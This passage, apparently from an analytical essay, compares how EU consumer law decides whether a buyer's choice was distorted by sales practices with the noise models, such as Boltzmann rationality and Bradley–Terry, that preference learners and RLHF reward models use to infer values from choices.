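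A seller can also profit from a prediction that is too unreliable to meet the threshold. A shop might have 10,000 customers, 1,000 of whom have money problems serious enough to impair their judgement. Its software flags 800 of them, but also 900 of the other 9,000. Only 47% of the 1,700 flagged customers are vulnerable, so the shop does not know with reasonable certainty that any particular flagged customer is vulnerable. Yet it has found 80% of the vulnerable customers and can charge those 800 people more.

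The proposal doesn't require extra data, which addresses the privacy objection that participants raised at CCIA's meeting. But combined with the certainty threshold, this gives a shop a reason to avoid finding out whom its prices affect. A rule could instead depend on whether a seller's prices rise in response to signs of distress, such as repeated searches for emergency loans. An authority could test this with made-up customer profiles, without identifying any vulnerable person.

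The proposal gives indebted adults less protection from personalised advertising. Article 12 would prohibit advertisements based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses special categories of data, which include health but not debt. The Commission had earlier considered a broader rule. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the consultation, lists advertisements that exploit personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states among the practices of concern. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 does not. The shop's midnight message could still be unlawful under the general rules on misleading or aggressive practices.

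### Rules that apply to every buyer

Much of the proposal regulates designs directly, which avoids having to decide who is vulnerable. Its Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that the Directive covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a furniture shop.

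The part of Article 10 that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes refers to "consumers" rather than "average consumers". A court might still interpret this to mean the average consumer, as the Court of Justice did with the law on unfair contract terms. If so, a design that manipulates only tired or anxious people could fall outside the general prohibition.

Ten designs would need no such assessment, because the proposal adds them to the blacklist. They include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could itself add designs to this part of the list. Sibony and colleagues want that power to cover the whole blacklist, so that the Commission could also add new practices in physical shops.

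Any breach of the proposal's chapter on digital fairness would automatically count as unfair. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, which is one reason it chose a regulation over a directive. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Shortly before the proposal was published, BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supported it for setting clearer limits.

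Some of the stricter rules still apply only to a fixed group. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that certain restrictions would apply only to minors. For example, if a game is directed at minors or its maker knows that they play it, virtual currencies bought with real money would have to be off by default for them, and only a parent could approve turning the currencies on. For an adult who spends too much on the same game at night, the maker would only have to show what each item costs in real money.

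Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using a service every day. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% had wanted consumers to opt in.

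An off switch works best for people who use it before they need it. The bookkeeper could turn off a shopping app's endless feed on a free afternoon, but at one in the morning she is more likely to keep scrolling than to look for the setting.

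## The noise models that preference learners assume

A judge can decide case by case whether debt or tiredness impaired a buyer's judgement, but people who build preference learners must give the software a formula in advance for how choices depart from what the chooser wants. Most use a version of the same formula, which dates from the 1950s. It suits people who waver between options but not people who keep making the same mistake.

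### From choices to values

Suppose a café customer orders soup on seven days out of ten and salad on the other three. A preference learner represents how much the customer wants each dish as a number, which economists call a utility and machine-learning researchers usually call a reward. The learner cannot observe these numbers, so it uses the noise model to calculate how probable the ten orders would be under different numbers, and keeps the ones that make the orders most probable.

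Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same method to long sequences of actions, such as a driver's turns on the way to work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns more of them. The inverse method infers the rewards from observed behaviour.

The simplest noise model is perfect choice, under which people always take the option they value most. If u(a) stands for the value of option a, then

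P(a) = 1 if u(a) is higher than the value of every other option, and 0 if another option has a higher value.

This formula cannot explain the café orders unless soup and salad have exactly the same value, and that would be true even if only one lunch in a thousand were a salad. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that assumes perfect choice is not guaranteed to find the right values if people depart from the model in any way.

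A small improvement is to allow for occasional random slips. The customer picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best option. With n options,

P(best option) = 1 − ε + ε/n.

If the customer orders soup at seven of ten lunches, the learner then infers that the customer prefers soup and that ε is 0.6. It still cannot tell how much more the customer likes soup, because under this model people order a dish they hate as often as one they like almost as much as their favourite.

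### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / the sum of exp(βu(b)) over every option b on offer.

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people choose the better option. If β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows the model approaches perfect choice. With two options, the result depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value:

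| β × difference in value | Better option chosen | Worse option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

The café orders fit best if this product is about 0.85. Unlike the random-slip model, this model lets a learner infer how strong a preference is from how often someone departs from it.

The Boltzmann formula is a special case of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under Luce's rule, each option has a positive weight, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Boltzmann rationality sets the weight at exp(βu(a)). *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites Luce as a source for the formula.

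Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Dan Ariely's experiment with subscriptions to *The Economist* contradicts this, because adding an offer that nobody chose reversed which of the other two was more popular. No Boltzmann model with fixed values and a fixed β can produce both results.

### Training language models on comparisons

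With only two options, Boltzmann rationality becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things compared in pairs:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces this family of models to 1927 and describes learning from pairwise comparisons as central to aligning language models with human preferences. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices.

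Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1. With β set at 1, the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the penalty 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over many comparisons, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but many also use the Bradley–Terry formula, according to *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026).

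According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula assumes that preferences do not form cycles, that a single score captures everything that matters about an answer, that the choice depends only on the difference between two scores, and that it does not matter which annotator is choosing. The textbook adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

The choice of β often matters little, because the model's predictions depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value between the two answers. If an annotator values one answer at 3 and another at 1, and has a β of 0.5, the product is 1 and the model predicts that the annotator will pick the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling β to 1 and halving the values to 1.5 and 0.5 gives the same product, and so the same prediction. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish an unreliable annotator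 with strong preferences from a more reliable one with weaker preferences.

The two annotators rank the answers in the same order, which is why Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β does not harm the ranking a learner infers. It does distort the scale of the inferred preferences, which matters if the learner has to weigh one person's preferences against another's or against a cost in euros.

### Which mistakes the formula allows

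Under the Boltzmann model, people are more likely to make mistakes when the options are close in value. The wording and arrangement of the options have no effect on error, and people never choose the worse of two options more often than the better one.

Researchers have found some support for the first. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements that one answer was "slightly better" were less consistent than judgements that it was "much better", as the Boltzmann model predicts. If all the comparisons had been equally difficult and the errors independent, 68% agreement would mean that people picked the answer they really preferred about 80% of the time.

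The second is much harder to defend. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choice by differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. A Boltzmann learner that did not record the position would assign a higher value to the pair on the right.

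Errors in the data used to train language models are also biased in particular directions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing data on whether content was harmful. The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so removing them should have changed the averages much less. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes to test one possible cause, that the conditions in which paid annotators work affect what they prefer.

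The third implication fails whenever a bias is strong enough to mislead a majority. In the Italian experiment that hid information behind three dots, most people chose the package that earned them less. A Boltzmann learner would infer that they preferred it, and would become more certain with every additional participant, because it assumes that mistakes average out in large samples.

Researchers can also try to change how people choose instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare two paths through a task. They asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to make people judge the quality of the decisions, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to make them judge only what had happened so far. The approach makes sense if the developer knows which judgement they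 need, but it relies on people's sensitivity to wording, which the Boltzmann model leaves out.

### Why more observation does not reveal the noise model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a learner cannot work out both people's values and their errors from behaviour alone, however long it watches. The paper uses "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including all their reasoning, biases and slips. The learner sees only the behaviour, and has to split it into a planner and a set of values.

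For any behaviour and any values at all, some planner connects the two. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the values are. Suppose a shopper buys a kettle if there is a countdown clock on the page and leaves without it if there is not. Three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

- The shopper values nothing and acts mechanically.
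- The shopper values doing exactly this, buying with a clock and leaving without one, and always takes the action with the highest immediate value.
- The shopper hates doing exactly this, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate value.

Watching the shopper on more websites would not help, because the absurd explanations still fit even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, some values compatible with the behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

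Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest available. Simplicity also cannot separate a sensible explanation from its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and plans to get the reverse of what they want, because the program for the opposite needs only two extra minus signs.

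Opposite values can also be realistic explanations of the same action. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. If she wants money and judges by the odds, she calls because she will probably win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger, and call expecting to lose.

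A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than the absurd ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

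People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", not learned from behaviour alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A preference learner needs such assumptions as well. Without them, a system that shows people manipulative advertisements could infer from the resulting sales that the buyers really like the products.

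### Adding particular biases

A designer can supply some of these assumptions by specifying the mistakes people make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) considered someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A Boltzmann learner would infer that this person wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues kept the Boltzmann formula for random errors, but also modelled false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

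They modelled this tendency as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is valued at only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two are valued at about $3.44 and $3.23. People with this bias make plans and then abandon them when the tempting option gets close.

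In the main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This person is "naive", meaning that they did not foresee the temptation, whereas a "sophisticated" person would have taken a longer route to avoid the shop. In three simulated trips, the person ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model still gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because they had been heading there and gave in on the way. When the model did not include this bias, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

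A probability of 0.59 is only a little better than even, which is reasonable after three trips. In a separate test, 120 people rated explanations for the routes and rated those involving temptation highest. This shows that the model explains behaviour as people do, but both could be wrong about what the walker wants. Later researchers have modelled other limitations in the same way. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models imperfect memory, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models people who are still finding out what they like.

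In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn human biases from data, because nobody has a complete list of them. One way was to observe behaviour in tasks with known rewards, and another was to assume that people's planning was close to the Boltzmann model and use the data to correct that assumption. They concluded that learning biases was difficult without such prior knowledge. When the rewards are known, only the planner is unknown, which avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. However, the learner must still assume that people make the same mistakes in tasks where the rewards are unknown.

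### Giving some choices less weight

A more modest change keeps the Boltzmann formula but varies β. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies learning from several people who differ in how reliably they choose. Other researchers have estimated a separate β for each type of feedback, such as comparisons, demonstrations and corrections.

Suppose a learner is deciding whether one answer is 1 point better or 1 point worse than another. A vote from an annotator with a β of 2 counts as much as four votes from an annotator with a β of 0.5. This weighting helps if the less reliable annotator is merely careless. If they are biased, a low β makes their votes count for less but never turns a vote for one answer into evidence for the other.

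Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimated the probability D that a bias had influenced the annotator's choice, and the researchers calculated

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. The judge considered the answer that the annotator had chosen as well as the question. An annotator who avoided the bias on a tricky question therefore kept a high β.

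The test of the method used about 29,000 multiple-choice problems covering 29 biases. Simulated annotators compared the correct answer to each problem with one that a biased person would give, and chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on these choices, 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with the variable β.

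The method can overcome a biased majority because three votes with a β of 0.1 together pull the scores less than one vote with a β of 0.9. But it depends on whether the judge can recognise the bias. For biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. For the four biases on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its systematic errors.

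These results are good evidence that a learner can use outside knowledge of biases. However, the annotators were simulated, and every problem had an answer that the researchers considered correct, which a choice between two writing styles does not have. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide that someone did not mean what they chose. They defend the practice by saying that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found people to be less rational.

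### When annotators want different things

Disagreement between annotators can look like error when nobody has made a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but does not appear in the learner's data, including who the annotator is, the standard they apply and their biases.

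Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group and lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. These values are invented. Mentioning the grant is then worth an average of 3.2 points per user. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so a Bradley–Terry model gives that answer the higher score.

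Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the learner compares all pairs of options equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their average probability of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. The ranking reflects how many people prefer an option, but largely not how strongly they prefer it. This way of ranking also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

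The learner may not be able to fix this by sorting annotators into types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that the mixture of preferences behind a set of choices cannot be identified if annotators only choose between two options, and that they have to rank at least three. In the college chatbot's comparisons, a 20% minority with different needs would look the same as a 20% rate of careless mistakes.

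Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the choices. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The method detected the conflict, and a reward model that avoided answers with widely varying scores was much less likely to favour answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety rules. Developers would still have to decide whose preferences should prevail.

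### How far a wrong noise model distorts the values

Every noise model is wrong to some extent, so it matters whether small errors in the model produce small errors in the inferred values. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they could not see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the distant reward could not be worth much more.

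In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how errors in the assumed model of human behaviour affect the values a learner infers. In the worst case, a tiny difference between the assumed and actual behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred values. To prove this, however, they had to construct a person whose behaviour was odd at exactly the points the learner observed. They also proved that the expected error in the values is at most proportional to the error in the noise model under a condition called strong log-concavity. This condition roughly means that raising the value of something never makes a person who already prefers it turn away from it.

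Their experiments supported the second result. In three simulated grids, a walker could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or try to reach a larger one past dangerous squares, with a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction at each step. Some walkers underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The researchers also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In both settings, the inferred values became more accurate as the noise model came closer to the actual behaviour.

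The learner's task was easy, though, because in each experiment it had to infer only one number, either the size of the larger reward or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. If someone values soup 0.001 more than salad and the learner infers the reverse, the inferred values are almost identical to the true ones, but the preference is backwards.

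In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate found that a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data identifies the best action in every situation if people choose that action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their other choices. But the learner is certain to rank all possible courses of action correctly only if the value of β is its sole error. The first finding explains why the Boltzmann model works well for ordinary carelessness, but it does not cover a bias that misleads most people.

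The 2024 paper measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of values rank every course of action identically. Skalse and Abate proved that nearly identical behaviour can come from values almost 1 apart. They also proved that any mistake about how much people discount the future, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5, which they consider very large.

Some parts of a person's values cancel out and so do not affect their behaviour. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, receiving €100 now and paying €110 in a year is worth nothing overall, and the same is true of €100 million now and €110 million in a year. A learner that wrongly assumes a rate of 5% would treat the larger deal as a loss of nearly €5 million. If values can contain terms that cancel out like this, the error from a slightly wrong rate can outweigh everything the learner has correctly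 inferred.

These are worst cases that assume people might value almost anything. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner may avoid some of them if its designers restrict the values it considers, as long as they don't exclude the true ones. Hong and colleagues in effect did this by leaving only one number unknown. It may be safe to assume that only the food and the price matter to a café customer, but it is harder to list what matters to someone choosing a loan.

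## The legal model and the noise models compared

A noise model turns choices into estimates of value. The Directive is meant only to settle when a seller may rely on a buyer's choice. Still, a preference learner could use its tests as a rule and accept a choice as the chooser's own unless a seller's practice distorted it. To check for distortion, one imagines how a benchmark person would respond to the offer with and without the objectionable feature. How much that person knows and notices depends on the product, the circumstances and sometimes the group the practice affects.

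A court applying the rule judges a practice as a whole, not individual buyers. If it condemns a web page, every purchase made there becomes suspect, including those by people who would have bought anyway. In the invented example of the phone-contract page that misled mainly people over 80, a learner that discarded all the purchases would lose 94,280 sound choices to remove 5,720 bad ones. If the court cleared the page, the learner would keep the bad choices along with the sound ones.

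Neither the judgments nor the machine-learning papers compare this rule with Boltzmann rationality, so the comparison must be inferred from the two definitions.

| | The legal standard | Boltzmann rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | Systematic | Random |
| Presentation of the offer | Can decide the case | Has no effect |
| Source of the error | The seller's conduct | The chooser |
| Differences between people | A separate benchmark for some groups | Often one β for everyone |
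| Status | A norm that takes account of facts | A description that depends on a norm |
| Result | A verdict on the practice | An estimate of value |

### What the differences mean for a learner

Boltzmann errors do not systematically favour any particular option. Some borrowers take insurance they do not want and others forget to ask for insurance they do want, but in a large sample most people still end up with what they prefer. The Directive does not cover such slips. A shopper who orders the wrong colour of kettle from a clear page has no claim under it, even if another law lets them return the kettle. A distortion is an error that the seller's practice would cause a reasonably careful person to make, so it recurs across buyers. The two models therefore cover largely separate errors, and a learner could use both.

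The Boltzmann formula leaves out how a product is presented, but a designer can add this by treating "insurance offered with the loan" and "insurance offered a week later" as different products. The formula will then fit the data, but the learned preferences will include a liking for being offered insurance with a loan, and an assistant that relied on them would arrange more such offers. A court avoids this problem by keeping the product fixed and comparing presentations.

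The parameter β describes the chooser, whereas consumer law starts with the seller's conduct. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, finds the same division of duties in disputes from fifteenth-century England onwards: sellers must be honest, and buyers must look after their own interests. The seller's conduct is also convenient evidence for a learner, because software can record a page's layout, its default settings and the time of a message more easily than the buyer's tiredness. The seller's interests are a clue to the direction of the buyer's error. A lender that earns a commission on insurance has a reason to design a page that leads people to accept it, but none to design one that leads them to refuse it. A learner could sensibly treat acceptances on that page as weaker evidence of preference than refusals.

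Giving people over 80 a lower β would not reproduce the legal exception for vulnerable groups. The learner would fit its conclusions mostly to younger people, whereas under the exception the vulnerable group's reaction decides the case. The exception also depends on the particular practice or product, while a single β for each person applies to all of that person's choices. A retired undertaker of 85 may misread a crowded phone page and still be an excellent judge of funeral plans, but a single low β would discount both choices.

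The Boltzmann model is only partly a description, so it differs less from a legal norm than it appears to. Data can refute parts of it, as the experiment with subscriptions to *The Economist* did. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that data cannot establish how the model divides behaviour into wants and errors. A designer who picks the model therefore assumes that people mostly choose what they want. Judges must give reasons for an assumption like that, while designers need not.

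But a norm can bind buyers to something they did not want. In the earlier streaming example, a court might hold every subscriber to the full year, including the 30% who thought they were buying a single month. A learner that copied the verdict would wrongly record that all of them wanted a year's subscription.

The verdict translates easily into the Boltzmann formula, where setting a choice aside means giving it a β of zero, so that it does not move the estimate. Horter and colleagues used a graded version, lowering β as the suspicion of bias increased. A court cannot grade its verdict this way, because the trader has to know whether to change the page. A learner that is 60% sure of a distortion can give the choice some weight and look for better evidence.

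### One insurance policy, two answers

Suppose a lender randomly assigns its borrowers to two groups. It offers the first group insurance together with the loan, and 80% take it. It offers the second group the same insurance at the same price seven days after they sign for the loan, and 30% take it. The figures are invented, but the procedures resemble the joint sale at Compass Banca and the delay that the Italian authority wanted.

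Let v stand for how much more a borrower values having the insurance than not having it. If p is the share who take it, the Boltzmann model gives

v = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Choices the learner sees | Share taking insurance | v if β = 1 | v if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered with the loan | 80% | +1.39 | +0.69 |
| Offered after seven days | 30% | −0.85 | −0.42 |
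| Both groups, weighted equally | 55% | +0.20 | +0.10 |

A learner that sees only the joint offers infers that borrowers want the insurance, while one that sees only the delayed offers infers that they do not. Choosing a different positive β changes the size of the inferred preference but not its sign. A learner that pools the two groups infers a slight preference for insurance, which describes neither group.

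More data makes the learner more confident but does not resolve the question. With 100 borrowers in each group, the standard error of each estimate is between 0.2 and 0.25. With 10,000 in each group, it is about a tenth of that, but the difference between the groups is still 2.23.

A designer could add a framing term f for the joint offer:

P(takes insurance) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + f))),

with β set at 1 and f at zero after the seven days. If v is −0.85 and f is 2.23, the formula gives exactly 80% and 30%. On this reading borrowers do not want the insurance, and the joint offer pushes them into it.

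The same figures also fit the opposite explanation. Perhaps borrowers want the insurance, so that v is +1.39, but a week later many are put off by another form, and the delay lowers the total by 2.23. Or perhaps what they want changes. Someone who has just signed for a large debt may worry about falling ill, then learn during the week that her employer would continue to pay her. In that case +1.39 and −0.85 are both correct for the day on which the borrowers decided. Mixtures of these explanations fit equally well. Because the borrowers were assigned at random, the figures show that timing changed the decisions of at least half of them, but not which timing led people to choose what they wanted.

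A court's verdict can settle which reading to use. If the court finds that the paperwork would lead a careful borrower to believe that the loan depended on the insurance, the joint choices are distorted. A learner that follows the court should then rely on the delayed choices, infer −0.85 and treat the 2.23 as error. If the court finds instead that the lender explained the position clearly and left borrowers free to refuse, the learner has to accept both sets of choices and treat the difference as a change in what people wanted. The percentages are the same in both cases, but the findings differ on what the lender did and how a careful borrower would have understood it.

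The Digital Fairness Act proposal would make some of these cases easier to decide. Its blacklist has 62 entries, according to Dolejš's Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. One entry covers online designs that make the highlighted option seem like the only one. If the lender's web page did that, a learner could set aside the joint choices without anyone having to predict how a careful borrower would react.

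More data could help answer the factual part of the question. The lender might make the joint offer to a third group and add a prominent sentence saying that the insurance is optional. If only 35% of them took it, v would be −0.62. The sentence would have removed 2.01 of the 2.23, so misunderstanding would probably explain most of the difference. If 78% took it, the sentence would have removed only 0.12.

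This result helps only someone who has already decided that a borrower's choice to buy insurance should not count if the borrower wrongly thought the insurance was compulsory. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but people will disagree more about a borrower who knew the insurance was optional and felt awkward refusing it in front of the person approving the loan.

### Welfare economics without suspect choices

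The formal model most similar to the legal rule comes from economics. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) aims to use people's choices to judge what makes them better off, without assuming that each person has one consistent set of preferences. It describes a choice by the options on offer and an "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the timing or wording of an offer, that may affect what people choose but that the analyst does not treat as a reason for wanting it.

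Under their basic rule, option x is unambiguously better for someone than option y only if that person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. A borrower who takes insurance with the loan but refuses it a week later has chosen each option when the other was available, so the method ranks neither above the other.

An analyst can reduce the ambiguity by removing choices made under suspect conditions. Bernheim and Rangel's example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps into the road and is hit by a car from the right. Nobody concludes that the visitor wanted this, because other evidence shows that they did not see the car. If the analyst removes the joint offer on similar grounds, the borrower is judged better off without insurance, whereas removing the delayed offer gives the opposite result.

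The method can also give a range of monetary values. Suppose a borrower would pay up to €300 for the policy when signing for the loan, but only €100 a week later. Buying it for €80 is a gain by either valuation, and buying it for €350 is a loss by both. At €200, the method doesn't determine whether the purchase is a gain or a loss unless the analyst has a reason to exclude one of the two occasions.

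Bernheim and Rangel look for the fault in how the chooser perceived the options, regardless of who caused it, so the pedestrian's error counts even though nobody deceived them. A court applying the Directive needs a trader to blame. It also has to reach a decision. The authority bears the burden of proof, so if it cannot prove a distortion, the lender may go on selling in the same way, even in some cases that Bernheim and Rangel would leave open.

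A preference learner can leave a case undecided. It could record the value of the insurance as a range from −0.85 to +1.39 and ask the borrower a question before recommending anything. If it used only the pooled figure of +0.20, it would recommend the policy straight away.

The economic method lacks a way to decide which conditions are suspect. If analysts exclude very few choices, they can rank few options, but if they exclude many, the ranking mostly reflects their own idea of a good decision. Consumer law can help because it has a long record of decisions on which sales practices make a choice suspect.

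### Objections to borrowing the legal standard

One objection is that the legal test treats whatever people choose without the distortion as what they truly prefer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden made a similar objection to behavioural economics in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that economists who correct people's choices for bias assume that everyone has an inner rational self with consistent preferences, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such a self. A borrower who has a week to think may still not know what insurance is worth to her. She may also underestimate the chance of illness and make a worse decision than she would have on the first day.

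The best reply is that a court does not have to find that the undistorted decision would have been right. A learner can likewise treat the delayed choice as better evidence than the joint choice without assuming that it is right.

The reply works as long as there is a plain version of the offer to compare with. A video feed that has adapted to its user for years has no obvious plain version, and it may have changed what the user enjoys. Under the proposal, continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes. She also observes that enjoying a service is little evidence that people want companies to keep testing ways to hold their attention for longer than they intended. Neither the legal test nor the Boltzmann model works well in this case.

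A more specific worry is that trade policy shaped the legal standard. The Court defined the average consumer as attentive partly to stop national rules from keeping out foreign goods, and trade is still one of the law's purposes. The European Commission lists easier cross-border business among the three aims of its proposal, along with reducing harm to consumers and improving traders' compliance. A system that helps someone choose insurance doesn't need to promote trade, so this reason for assuming an attentive consumer doesn't apply to it.

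A designer can answer this by keeping the test's structure but changing its threshold. Suppose an assistant would cost its user €200 by acting on a distorted choice and €50 by ignoring a genuine one. It should ignore the choice once the probability of distortion exceeds 20%, the point at which the expected costs are equal (0.2 × €200 = 0.8 × €50). The legal threshold reflects other costs, such as a manufacturer's expense in redesigning a wrapper for one country, so developers should not use the outcomes of cases like *Mars* as training examples of undistorted choice. The Court's reasons are more useful, because developers can see in them where trade affected the result.

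The legal rule also does not cover mistakes that no seller caused. If a borrower buys insurance because she has forgotten that her job already provides it, she wastes her money, but the lender may have done nothing wrong, and her choice stands under the rule.

One defence is that correcting such mistakes gives outsiders a great deal of power. Dickinson is already uneasy about the Digital Services Act because he reads its ban on manipulative design as covering truthful but very persuasive offers that regulators think people would be better off declining. A preference learner could go much further than a regulator, and its user might never find out. This is a good reason for a system not to overrule people silently, but it doesn't justify pretending that they made no mistake. The system could mention the existing cover and ask whether she still wants the policy.

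Asking again can correct an error without deciding who caused it. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reactions, describes how the proposal would require something similar for free trials. Consumers would get a reminder when the trial ended, and a paid contract would begin only if they expressly confirmed it. For a learner, that confirmation would be far better evidence of what the consumer wants than the original sign-up. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück, regrets that the rule would not cover trials at a token price such as €1, which is what the streaming service in the earlier example offers.

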